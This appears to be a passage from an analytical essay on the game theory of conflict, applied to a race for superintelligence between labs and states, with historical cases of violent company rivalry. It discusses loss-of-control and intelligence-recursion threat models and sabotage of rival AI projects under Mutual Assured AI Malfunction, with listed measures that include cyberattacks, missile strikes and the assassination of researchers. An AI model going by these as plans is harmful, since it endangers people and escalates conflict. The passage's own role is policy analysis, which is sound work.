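This problem can also arise between equals. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to. The threat of retaliation can discourage cheating in most repeated dealings, but it doesn't work here because the victim would be dead.

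A large advantage from striking first has this effect. Suppose whichever side attacks first in the $100 example has a 75% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. If the chance is 65%, an attack is worth $45, and the sides can still settle. Fearon thought that advantages large enough to rule out every settlement were rare. In July 1914, European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, but even they did not think this made war unavoidable, and they had already lived in peace with the same weapons. More often, a first-strike advantage leaves fewer possible settlements, which makes other obstacles to agreement more dangerous.

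A winner-takes-all prize could make fighting preferable to any equal split, even if everyone kept their promises. Fearon assumed that leaders would rather have half of what they want for certain than a 50% chance of all of it, but someone who wants to remake the world without constraint might prefer the gamble. If complete control is worth $100 to such a person and shared control only $25, they would choose a war worth $30 over sharing. Fearon doubted that many leaders had felt this way, though Hitler may have been an exception.

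### How long rivals can live without a ruler

If rivals settle without anyone to enforce the deal, each has to stay able to fight. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) studied how long such an arrangement can last. Hirshleifer used "anarchy" to mean a system, not necessarily a chaotic one, in which contestants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Examples include gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition, gold miners defending their claims in California and male elephant seals fighting over females.

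In Hirshleifer's model, each contestant divides its resources between producing income and fighting to protect or enlarge the resources it can use later. He found that several contestants can continue this way only if fighting is not too decisive and each one's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

Decisiveness matters because resources can pay for more fighting. Suppose one group holds 60% of the land and another 40%, and both use the same fraction of their resources for fighting. The larger group then has 1.5 times as many fighters. After each round of fighting, suppose the ratio between the groups' land equals the ratio between their fighters, raised to the power m. The larger group's share of the land changes as follows:

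| Decisiveness (m) | At the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 65% | 71% | 80% | 96% |

When m is 0.5, having more fighters brings a less than proportional gain, so the smaller group recovers. When m is 1.5, each gain helps the larger group make a bigger one, and that group soon has almost everything.

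Even if m is low enough for both groups to survive as equals, fighting may use up too much of their income. In a simple version of this contest, two equal groups share 100 units of resources, and each unit can support either one unit of production or one unit of fighting. Each group then does best to spend a fraction m/(2 − m) of its resources on fighting:

| Decisiveness (m) | Share spent on fighting | Income left for each group |
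|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 43 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9 |

If a group needs an income of 20 to survive, the arrangement breaks down once m rises above 0.75. Adding more groups makes it more fragile. With m at 0.5, three groups would each have an income of 20, just enough to survive, but four would have only 14 each.

According to Hirshleifer, anarchy can give way to hierarchy, in which contestants come under some form of rule, or to "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources for long and everyone consumes what they can find. Fish in the open sea live in amorphy because their food moves around too much for them to defend a territory. In AI, the extreme form of hierarchy would be a singleton. Amorphy would be more like an industry in which every discovery leaked immediately.

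In *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, Dowd (1997) objected that Hirshleifer had analysed only one kind of anarchy, in which contestants settle disputes by violence. The objection matters for AI companies because they have many ways to settle disputes without violence or a ruler, such as licences, shared standards and private arbitrators.

### When caring about the future makes war likelier

Hirshleifer's contestants keep fighting over shares of the resources. Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas showed in 2000 why rivals who could settle peacefully in every period might instead fight one war to end the contest. In their survey *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007), they explain that a victory can strengthen the winner's position for years, while a series of short settlements leaves both sides facing each other as before. A side that cares enough about those years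 may fight even though settling would be better for it today.

This is surprising, because people who care about the future usually have more reason to fear retaliation, and so to cooperate. But a rival that has lost everything cannot retaliate.

This example uses a model by McBride and Skaperdas. In each period, two equally strong rivals share 1 unit, and each has to spend 0.1 on arms to defend its half. If they fight, the war destroys 0.4 in that period only. The winner gets the remaining 0.6 and then 1 unit in every later period, without needing arms. The loser gets nothing.

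The discount factor is what a unit in the next period is worth today. If it is 0.5, a unit in every period is worth 2 units starting now, or 1 unit starting in the next period. If it is 0.8, these values are 5 and 4. A rival therefore makes the following comparisons:

- **At 0.5**, settling is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Fighting is worth half of (0.6 + 1), minus 0.1 for arms, which is 0.7.
- **At 0.8**, settling is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. Fighting is worth half of (0.6 + 4), minus 0.1 for arms, which is 2.2.

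If the rivals settle, they avoid destroying 0.4 now but have to spend 0.2 on arms in every later period. At a discount factor of 2/3, that later spending has a present value of 0.4, so settling and fighting are equally good. Fighting is better at any higher discount factor.

Both rivals would do better still if neither had to arm:

| Discount factor | Settle and stay armed | Fight | Settle without arms |
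|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2/3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Fearon's puzzle therefore has an answer even when neither side hides anything. A better settlement exists, but neither side can trust the other to stay disarmed. A payment between the sides doesn't help, because together they expect more from a war than from an armed peace. Halving both sides' arms would help if each could verify the other's cuts, because fighting would then be better only at a discount factor above 0.8.

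### What makes fighting pay

If a period in the example is a year, the rivals do better by fighting than by settling when they discount the future by less than 50% a year, which is yearly spending on arms (0.2) divided by the damage from the war (0.4). Most governments and companies are more patient than that, so war looks very attractive in the example. But this result depends on the rivals spending a fifth of everything they share on arms. If they spent 2.5%, roughly what the world spends on its armed forces, the limit would fall from 50% to 6.25%. If the war also destroyed two years of output instead of 40% of one, the limit would be 1.25%.

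A larger prize can make war less attractive. Suppose the prize in the example doubles, but each side still spends 0.1 on arms and a war still destroys 40% of one period's prize. The damage doubles to 0.8 while the saving on arms stays the same, so fighting pays only if the discount factor is above 0.8, up from 2/3.

If the rivals choose how much to spend on arms, they spend twice as much when the prize is twice as large, as in Tullock's contest. The saving on arms from fighting and the damage it does then grow in proportion, so the size of the prize doesn't affect whether fighting pays. The decisiveness of weapons, m, does affect it, because more decisive weapons make both sides spend more on arms during an armed peace. If fighting destroys 40% of the prize, the equations of McBride and Skaperdas imply that it pays at a discount factor above about 0.72 when m is 0.1, above 0.5 when m is 0.5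 and above 0.39 when m is 1.

Fear of losing can stop rivals from fighting. In the example, the loser only stops receiving income. Suppose it also suffers further harm, such as losing its other property or its life. At a discount factor of 0.8, fighting is only 0.2 better than settling, and each side has a 50% chance of losing, so further harm worth more than 0.4 makes both prefer to settle. Heavier losses give contestants more reason to sabotage each other in a race that somebody is bound to win, but here the rivals can choose an armed peace in which nobody loses, unless one of them intends to fight anyway.

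Heavier arming may also make war more destructive. In the models in *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith and colleagues, 2014), cooperation is more likely when destruction depends on how heavily the sides have armed than when it does not. When it does, arms make peace more expensive but also make war more damaging, so they have opposite effects on the incentive to settle.

### A laboratory test

In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested the prediction about patience with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each game, two players competed for a prize of 100 points per round, and each paid 30 points in the first round, which represented the cost of arms. They then chose between "split" and "flip". The instructions did not mention war.

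If both players chose to split, they shared the prize and paid the same fee again in every round, leaving each with 20 points per round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. Flipping destroyed 30 points in the first round, so the winner earned 40 points and the loser lost 30. The winner then received 100 points in any later round, with no fee, and the loser received nothing.

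Each player chose only once per game. After each round, the computer decided at random whether there would be another. The chance of another round was zero, 50% or 75%, and players knew it before they chose. It served as the discount factor, since a future round is worth less if it may never happen. The theory predicted that players would flip when the chance was above one in three:

| Chance of another round | Average points if both split | Average points if either flips | Players who chose flip | Pairs that settled |
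|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Players were much more willing to fight, by flipping instead of splitting, when the game might continue. Of the 72 students, 39 flipped more often at both a 50% and a 75% chance of continuing than when there was only one round. But raising the chance from 50% to 75% had almost no further effect, even though it made flipping five times as profitable compared with splitting. Flipping rose only from 63% to 66%, a difference that could easily be random.

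When there was no second round, more than a quarter of the choices were flips, although splitting was worth four times as much. Some students may have enjoyed the gamble or misunderstood the game. A player who expected the other to flip also had nothing to lose by flipping too, because one flip was enough to start a fight. The same rule explains why so few pairs settled in the longer games, although about a third of the choices were splits.

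The experiment gives good evidence that people can follow this logic when someone explains the payoffs. It is weaker evidence about real rivals, because the players could not make offers, choose how much to arm or reduce their arms together. They also started with enough points to cover their losses and left with about $30 on average, so losing a fight did not ruin anyone.

### How well the models fit companies

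In these models, each side is a single decision-maker with no authority above it. Companies differ from this in several ways, most of which make a fight less likely.

Limited liability is an exception, because shareholders can lose what they have invested in a company but usually don't have to pay for any further damage it causes. If outsiders bear half the damage from the war in the example, the rivals lose 0.2 by fighting instead of 0.4, so they fight at a discount factor above 0.5 instead of 2/3. Decision-makers may bear even less of the damage. Fearon set aside wars that leaders start because they enjoy the benefits while others suffer the harm, but he thought such wars were very important in practice. A founder who controls a lab funded by other people could be in a similar position.

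However, shareholders often own parts of several competitors. With a discount factor of 0.8, someone who owned both rivals in the example would have 4.0 units if the rivals stayed armed against each other, 4.4 if they fought, and 5.0 if they merged without arming. Even without a common owner, one company can buy the other, and the seller can collect its money before it gives up control. Countries can rarely do this. Companies can therefore reach a monopoly by merging instead of fighting, although competition authorities may forbid it.

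A company's staff can also refuse to take part in an attack. An engineer whose manager asks them to help destroy a rival's data centre can resign or call the police. The company can dismiss employees who refuse, but it can't punish them the way an army punishes soldiers who disobey. This protection could weaken if AI agents could carry out the attack instead, since fewer people would have to agree to it.

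The biggest difference is that companies are subject to courts. McBride and Skaperdas assume that rivals cannot make long-term contracts about arms, and they suggest that such contracts may require independent courts. Two companies that can rely on a court to enforce an agreement do not have to choose between fighting and an expensive armed peace.

Companies can still find it worthwhile to fight in court. McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai (2014), in *Why Go to Court?*, apply the same theory to lawsuits and find that going to trial can be rational even when both sides have all the relevant information. A final judgment can end the need to prepare for the same dispute every year, much as a final victory ends the winner's need to buy arms. A trial is probably the closest that ordinary business comes to the war in these models, although the losing company survives.

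The models fit governments competing over AI much better than they fit labs, because no court can reliably force a powerful country to keep its promises. They would fit a lab only if the lab expected its AI to put it beyond the reach of the law. Such a lab would have a reason to fight the government as well as its rivals, because the government could still take the prize away.

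## When a rival is about to win for good

A settlement between countries is hardest to trust when one of them is about to become much stronger, since it will soon be able to break any promise it makes today. Its rival may then consider a preventive attack, striking now to avoid facing a much stronger opponent later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

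### Promises that a winner could break

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power must be before it can cause a war, even between rivals that hide nothing from each other. Suppose two equally strong countries share something worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20% of it. The winner would take the remaining 80, so each country expects 40 a year from fighting. An even split gives each 50, so they have no reason to fight.

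Now suppose both countries know that one of them will soon have a 95% chance of winning a war. The other could then expect only 5% of 80, or 4 a year, from fighting, so the stronger country could offer it 4 and keep 96. The stronger country might promise today to keep giving it 40, but after the shift it would have no reason to. So the weaker country does better to attack while the odds are still even.

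It would attack even if it expected to bargain well later. In Powell's model, the weaker country makes the offers, so it has to give up only the 76 that the stronger one could expect from a war. It keeps 24, which is still less than 40. Even if the stronger country handed over the whole 100 in the year before the shift, waiting would be worth 340 to the weaker country and fighting 440, at a discount rate of 10%.

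For patient countries, a preventive attack pays if the rise in the rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives a war, is greater than the share the war destroys. In the example, 45% of 80% is 36%, which is more than 20%. For countries that start with even odds, Powell's condition implies:

| Share of the prize a war destroys | An attack pays if the rival's chance of winning will rise above |
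|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 30% | 93% |
| A third or more | Never |

In this model, a country therefore won't attack if the war would be destructive enough. But a country that were certain its rival would destroy it after winning might attack no matter how much damage the war would do, since an even chance of survival is better than none.

The speed of the shift matters too. If the rival's chance of winning rose by five points a year for nine years, the two countries could reach a deal at the same 10% discount rate. The country losing ground would get most of the prize early on and less later, and neither would gain by attacking in any year. So a preventive war over AI is more likely if progress comes in a sudden burst, as Yudkowsky expected, than if several countries improve steadily.

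Better information does not always help prevent war. Powell gives the example of the British government in the late 1930s, which became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

AI might make some promises easier to keep. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to create a successor without that rule. But China would have to inspect the AI closely enough to trust it, and Delaney doubts that the United States would restrict itself so much.

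### Why governments would act before labs

Governments, unlike labs, can use military force to try to stop a lab from winning for good. A lab close to a decisive lead would worry foreign governments, which might fear conquest, and its own government, which might fear losing control of the country.

Carl Shulman, who later helped write *Racing to the Precipice*, made the second point in a guest post during the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He imagined a firm that could copy its engineers' brains in software and run each copy for less than a human wage. The firm would no longer need to hire experts, only to find more computers. A government could give it a large part of the country's server farms, enough to run millions of copies, which could work on making better and cheaper versions of themselves.

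Shulman expected any government that learned of this to take over the technology under national security laws, and thought it absurd to think officials would knowingly leave it in private hands. The firm's best hope would be to keep it secret. It might sell music, games and books without revealing what had made them, or quietly offer a few billionaires a share in return for computers.

Hanson objected that a profitable product gives a firm wealth but no special advantage in finding more, because anyone else with money can also invest in research. He also thought Shulman assumed that firms would build up wealth because they expected a war. Shulman replied that the first firm with cheap copies would get far more research per dollar than anyone else. The economist James Miller argued that a promising rival could still borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that this was true only while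 lenders trusted the law to protect them, and that a firm that won outright could ignore its creditors.

Hanson's objection weakens the case that one firm would pull far ahead of its rivals, but a government might seize a lab merely because officials believed the lab could do so. The prospect of nationalisation reduces what a lab's owners can expect to win, so they have less reason to fight for it. It also gives them a reason to hide their progress. Foreign governments might fear a nationalised lab more than a private one, because its AI would belong to a state with an army.

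Some American officials already favour a national race. In 2024, a US government commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn that the United States could provoke it into doing so.

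### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which countries sabotage any rival's project that looks like an attempt to dominate the world through AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

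There are two possible motives for sabotaging a rival that is close to building superintelligence. The rival might use the superintelligence to conquer everyone else, or it might lose control of the AI, which could then threaten everyone, including the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation with no human help, would clearly justify sabotage.

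A country would start with mild measures and escalate only if they failed. It might begin with cyberattacks that spoil a training run and go on to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. Delaney's list of possible measures also includes the repeated assassination of leading AI researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across much of the United States. A commercial race could therefore become lethal for a lab's staff even if no lab attacked another.

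Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to deter because frontier AI is hard to protect. It requires hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. Security at most labs is lax, and a powerful country could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. If a country expects its rivals to wreck an attempt at dominance, it has less reason to make one. Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence will last for some years, until countries can agree on inspections.

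Research on preventive war supports part of this argument. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises his work with Alexandre Debs, which found that war requires some uncertainty among rivals about whether a country is making a military investment that would give it a large and sudden advantage. If rivals could see this perfectly, the country would know that investing would bring on a preventive war, so it would not invest.

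Powell's example shows how good a rival's spying would have to be to deter a country from secretly building a decisive weapon. A country that holds back keeps 50 a year. If it builds the weapon, it gets 96 if it succeeds and 40 if its rival finds out in time and starts a war. Ignoring the cost of the weapon, holding back is better only if the rival has more than an 82% chance of finding out in time.

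Sabotage may deter less than war, because the victim can lose little more than the project. Suppose the project costs the equivalent of 5 a year and, if the rival wrecks it, the two countries go back to an even split. The rival then needs an 89% chance of stopping the project to deter it. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, similarly objected that a country loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined country would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would leave less for research.

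### Would sabotage keep the peace?

AI improves gradually, which makes its progress easier to miss than a missile launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a leader could advance in steps, each too small to justify an attack. Even an intelligence recursion may have no clear beginning, because labs are handing their research over to AI bit by bit.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a lab that trains a slightly better model may not realise that it has alarmed a foreign government, whereas a country that attacks a power grid knows it is attacking somebody. Early, mild sabotage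 might make the limit clearer if the victim understands it as a warning.

Rivals would also have to know what a lab's AI can do. Wildeford and Delaney point out that computing could move to hidden sites, and that outsiders may misjudge even a visible project. METR's researchers had trouble publishing what they learned inside Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation. Trade secrecy is less of an obstacle to spies, and weak security helps them. Delaney notes that a government that wanted MAIM to work might therefore choose not to give its labs the strongest possible cybersecurity. But the same weakness would let other countries steal the AI.

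Spreading a project's computers across many sites, or burying them, would make the project harder to stop but could also make the rivalry more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became immune to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that even this threat is credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting projects on this scale would take long enough to slow the race, and that rivals could treat the attempt as a warning.

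Any attack could lead to a wider war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might risk American domination rather than a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that countries would be tempted to attack even without MAIM, and that agreed limits and gradual escalation would make war less likely. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

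Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence
- if so, a 60% chance that China would act, delaying American AI by at least six months
- if so, a 60% chance that the United States would back down

Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as described, and a 17% chance that China would carry out serious attacks and the United States would not back down. These are one researcher's judgments, but if they are right, the threat would lead to a dangerous confrontation about two-thirds as often as it would restrain the leader.

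Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, while each dispersed and protected its data centres and kept up with the other's progress. This makes sense if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as he expects, because no single step would then give one country control. If it arrives suddenly, protected data centres would make it harder to stop a country that broke the promise.

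### A game of mutual sabotage

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper from June, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma that the countries play once. Their economies grow most if both cooperate, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. These invented payoffs to one country have the same structure:

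| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Country cooperates | 10 | 2 |
| Country sabotages | 12 | 4 |

A country gets 2 more by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both sabotage, and each ends up with 4 instead of the 10 it would get if neither did.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate. If the game above repeats every year and each year's payoff is worth 90% as much as the previous year's, permanent cooperation is worth 100, while sabotaging a trusting rival once and then facing sabotage forever is worth only 48.

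Wonder weapons could remove that restraint, because a defeated rival cannot retaliate. Suppose that sabotaging a trusting rival also gave the country a 40% chance of permanent supremacy, worth 20 a year from the next year on. The betrayal would then be worth about 106, slightly more than permanent cooperation. If the chance of supremacy were below about 36%, cooperation would still be worth more.

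In Root's last version, the race also increases risks that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control of AI, which could make them willing to cooperate against its spread. If any sabotage in the example lowered both countries' payoffs by another 3, sabotaging a cooperative rival would yield 9 instead of 12. A country would then cooperate if it trusted its rival to do so, but would still sabotage a rival it expected to sabotage it. The game would then be a stag hunt, like the choice between pausing and racing in Roussel and colleagues' model.

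### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

A country with nuclear weapons can do great damage to anyone who tries to conquer it. Tan assumes that this protection would disappear in an AGI race, because the winner would dominate in every field and the loser could not strike back. In an ordinary nuclear standoff, the fear of retaliation discourages a first strike. By Tan's formula, if a strike cost $100 billion, had a 10% chance of disarming the rival and would bring $2 trillion of damage if it failed, it would be worthwhile only for a prize above $19 trillion. Doubling the damage would raise that figure to $37 trillion. In Tan's race, the prospect of a worse disaster would not deter either side from going first.

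James Fearon, known for explaining why rivals usually do better to settle than fight, doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a country could protect its weapons with decoys, unpredictable movements and control systems cut off from outside networks. An attacker could not test its plan under real conditions, and a few surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's cities. If these obstacles kept the stronger country's chance of winning at 70% instead of 95%, a preventive attack would no longer be worthwhile in Powell's example.

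Governments may act on their fears even if Fearon is right. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, and that the mere fear of a disarming strike could lead them to attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concluded from RAND research on preventive attack that warning leaders about AI's power could be dangerous if those who believe in powerful AI are more likely to go to war over it. Keeping them ignorant also has risks, since they might then learn the truth suddenly and late.

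### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Its leaders knew that the monopoly would end, which gave them a motive for a preventive war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, often remembered as a pacifist, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, advocated a first strike, as Miller reminded Hanson in 2008. But his best-known remark in favour of one dates from 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

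The United States did not attack. Its restraint shows that a country can see that it is about to lose a temporary advantage and still not go to war. It also supports Yudkowsky's distinction between having an option to dominate and using it. The American option was limited, though, because the country had few bombs in the early years and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

Powell's condition can explain the peace without appealing to American virtue. The United States expected to lose an advantage, not to be at the mercy of the Soviet Union. Suppose its chance of winning a war was going to fall from 80% to 60%, and a war would have destroyed 20% of the prize. Attacking early would have preserved 16% of the prize but destroyed 20%. A country that expected a rival to gain superintelligence might face a much larger drop, so the American case is weak evidence of what it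 would do.

The Soviet Union's position was closer to that of a laggard in an AI race. The United States had the atomic bomb and it did not, so it spied and built its own, which took four years. Chinese labs that are only months behind have a similar reason to copy instead of attack, but they would lose that reason if AI began to improve too fast for them to catch up.

One peaceful outcome is also weak evidence about how often such crises end in war. If the chance of war had been 30%, peace would still have been more likely. Preventive attacks do happen when the target cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. An advanced AI project in a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally may therefore be in more danger than one in the United States or China.

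## What has kept business rivalry peaceful, and where it failed

Governments consider attacking their rivals partly because no court can protect them from a rival's future strength. Companies can usually turn to courts, and very few attack anyone, even with billions of dollars at stake. Whether AI companies would stay peaceful if they were competing for something larger than a market depends on what keeps companies peaceful now.

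### When a firm respects a limit

A limit can be a law or an agreement with rivals. A selfish firm respects it if:

gain from a breach < (chance of being caught × penalty) + loss of future cooperation

Suppose a lab could gain $10 billion by breaking into a rival's computers. The authorities have a 30% chance of catching it and would fine it $20 billion, so the expected fine is $6 billion. The distrust that followed would cost it another $6 billion on average. The total expected loss of $12 billion exceeds the gain, so the lab leaves its rival alone.

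If the break-in were worth $100 billion to the lab, only a fine above $313 billion would deter it. Few firms could pay that much, and limited liability means that shareholders don't owe the shortfall. If the lab were worth $50 billion, a court could take no more than $50 billion from it, even if the lab were certain to be caught.

Successful labs have more to lose than laggards. Anthropic's planned stock market listing could value it at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The cap that limited liability puts on penalties therefore matters most for a laggard, whose shares may soon be worth little anyway. Limited liability also doesn't keep anyone out of prison, and a manager who risks prison for the firm usually gets only a small part of what the firm gains.

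The other terms shrink if winning is final. A firm that will never need its rivals again loses nothing when they stop cooperating, and it may also be able to ignore the courts. Suppose a lab worth $200 billion could break a limit for a 20% chance at a $1 trillion prize, and the authorities catch 90% of offenders. The results depend on whether they could still punish a winner:

| | Expected gain ($ billion) | Expected penalty ($ billion) |
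|---|---|---|
| Courts can punish a winner and take back the prize | 20 | 180 |
| A winner is beyond the courts' reach | 200 | 144 |

The lab respects the limit in the first case and breaks it in the second, although detection is equally good in both.

### The East India companies

In the early 1600s, a company could control a world market by controlling a few islands in what is now Indonesia. According to *Race For Spices*, most cloves came from around Ambon (Amboyna), and the Banda Islands were the richest source of nutmeg. *Mercantilism as Strategic Trade Policy* (Irwin, 1991) reports that in the 20 years to 1620, the English East India Company bought goods for £356,288 in Asia and sold them for £1,914,600 in Europe, before shipping costs. Its investors earned about 25% a year in the first decade, roughly three times the interest rate in London.

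The Dutch East India Company (VOC) could make treaties, acquire land and build forts. No court in Asia had authority over both the VOC and its English rival, and their governments were many months away by ship. By 1618 the companies' clashes had become a full-blown war, according to Mostert's *Spice War* (2023). The two governments, which were at peace with each other, forced the companies to accept a treaty in 1619. It let the English buy a third of the spices if they paid a third of the cost of the forts. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the VOC's governor-general, obstructed English trade in every way he could without openly breaking the treaty.

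The islanders suffered far more than either company. In 1621 Coen took more than 1,600 men to the Banda Islands to secure the nutmeg monopoly. The VOC's mercenaries executed 44 local leaders, its troops deported the people they could catch, and thousands more died of hunger and disease in the mountains. About 14,000 of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants died, fled or became slaves.

Two years later, a Japanese soldier in the VOC's service asked questions about the defences of its fort at Amboyna. VOC officials tortured him until he confessed to an English plot to seize the fort, then tortured other suspects. An improvised tribunal of company employees condemned the accused, and the VOC executed ten English merchants and ten Japanese soldiers. Historians still disagree about whether there was a plot. Clulow, who wrote a book on the trial, thinks fear did much to drive it. In this account, VOC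 officials felt vulnerable in a region full of powerful states, and an imagined threat was enough to lead them from suspicion to mass execution.

Everybody knew who was responsible, but the penalty came 31 years later. In 1654, after a war between England and the Dutch Republic, arbitrators ordered the VOC to pay £85,000 to the English company and £3,615 to the victims' heirs. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payment of about £88,600 in 1654 would have been worth only about £4,600 in 1623.

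The English had begun to withdraw from the spice islands before the executions. Their departure rid the VOC of its main European rival there but did not give it a secure monopoly of cloves. Armed trading fleets from Makassar, a port to the west, bought cloves from islanders who resented the VOC's prices, and by 1625 the VOC's own clove shipments to the Netherlands had dried up. The commercial rivalry also drew in governments. *Competing Cousins* attributes the three Anglo-Dutch wars between 1652 and 1674 mainly to competition over shipping and trade.

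### The fur companies

Two centuries later, the Hudson's Bay Company and the Montreal-based North West Company fought over the fur trade in what is now western Canada. The winner would be the only buyer and could pay hunters less for their furs. The Red River area, around modern Winnipeg, mattered because it supplied pemmican, the preserved meat that fed the North West Company's canoe crews. The Hudson's Bay Company allowed Lord Selkirk to found a colony there in 1812, and two years later the colony's governor banned the export of pemmican.

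Britain, Canada and the Hudson's Bay Company all claimed jurisdiction over the area, but none had strong authority there. According to the history site Electric Canadian, these overlapping claims nearly left the settlement without effective government. *The Making of a Company Colony* (Bradford and Connors, 2020) describes how the company's directors began in these years to present it as the region's lawful government, even though it was one of the two competitors there.

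In March 1816 the Hudson's Bay Company seized a North West Company fort and then destroyed it. In June, a group of Métis (people of mixed Indigenous and European descent) allied with the North West Company met the colony's governor and his men at Seven Oaks. The fighting lasted a few minutes and killed 21 people on the governor's side and one Métis, according to Library and Archives Canada's *Excerpts from William B. Coltman's report*. William Coltman, the merchant who investigated for the Crown, concluded that neither side had intended to fight that day. Selkirk retaliated by capturing the North West Company's headquarters.

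Coltman arrived in 1817 with a small detachment of troops, arrested Selkirk and set bail at £6,000. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography entry *COLTMAN, WILLIAM BACHELER* says that his mission did little at first to discourage violence, but that his conciliatory report may have helped the companies merge in 1821. The courts convicted nobody for the killings at Seven Oaks.

Using the companies' letters, Carlos and Hoffman (1986) found in *The North American Fur Trade* that the merger gave the companies the highest joint profit they could make. But the companies had lost much of the gain while they bargained, because they kept depleting the animals. Carlos and Hoffman blame hidden information, uncertain legal rights and bargaining positions the companies could not easily retreat from. Fearon found much the same obstacles in wars between states. In a separate history of the trade, Carlos writes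 that the merged company remained the only major buyer until the late 1840s. In this case, lethal rivalry led to a stable monopoly that lasted about 25 years.

### The railroad wars

American railroads fought on a smaller scale, where courts contradicted one another or could not enforce their orders. In 1869 Jay Gould and Jim Fisk, who controlled the Erie Railway, tried to take over the Albany and Susquehanna, a line of about 140 miles useful for carrying Pennsylvania coal. Judges in New York City and Albany issued conflicting orders about who was in charge. Each side sent trainloads of men from its own end of the line. Two locomotives collided near a tunnel outside Binghamton, and hundreds of men fought there. The governor sent in the militia and put officials in charge of the line until a court ruled against Gould and Fisk.

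The Royal Gorge in Colorado, which led to the silver mines of Leadville, was a winner-takes-all prize because its narrowest part had room for only one track. From 1878 the Santa Fe and the Denver and Rio Grande railroads both hired armed men to hold it. In 1879 the US Supreme Court upheld the Rio Grande's prior right to the gorge, but armed men continued to seize stations in a related dispute over a lease. Under a settlement in 1880, the Rio Grande bought the track that the Santa Fe had built, and the two companies agreed where each could expand. Few people died in either railroad war, and the authorities stopped both much sooner than the arbitrators settled the Amboyna dispute.

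### How much these cases prove

People remember these conflicts because they were violent, so we can't use them to estimate how often a valuable prize leads to fighting. They also don't show that weak authority caused the violence, since many companies have traded in badly governed places without attacking anyone.

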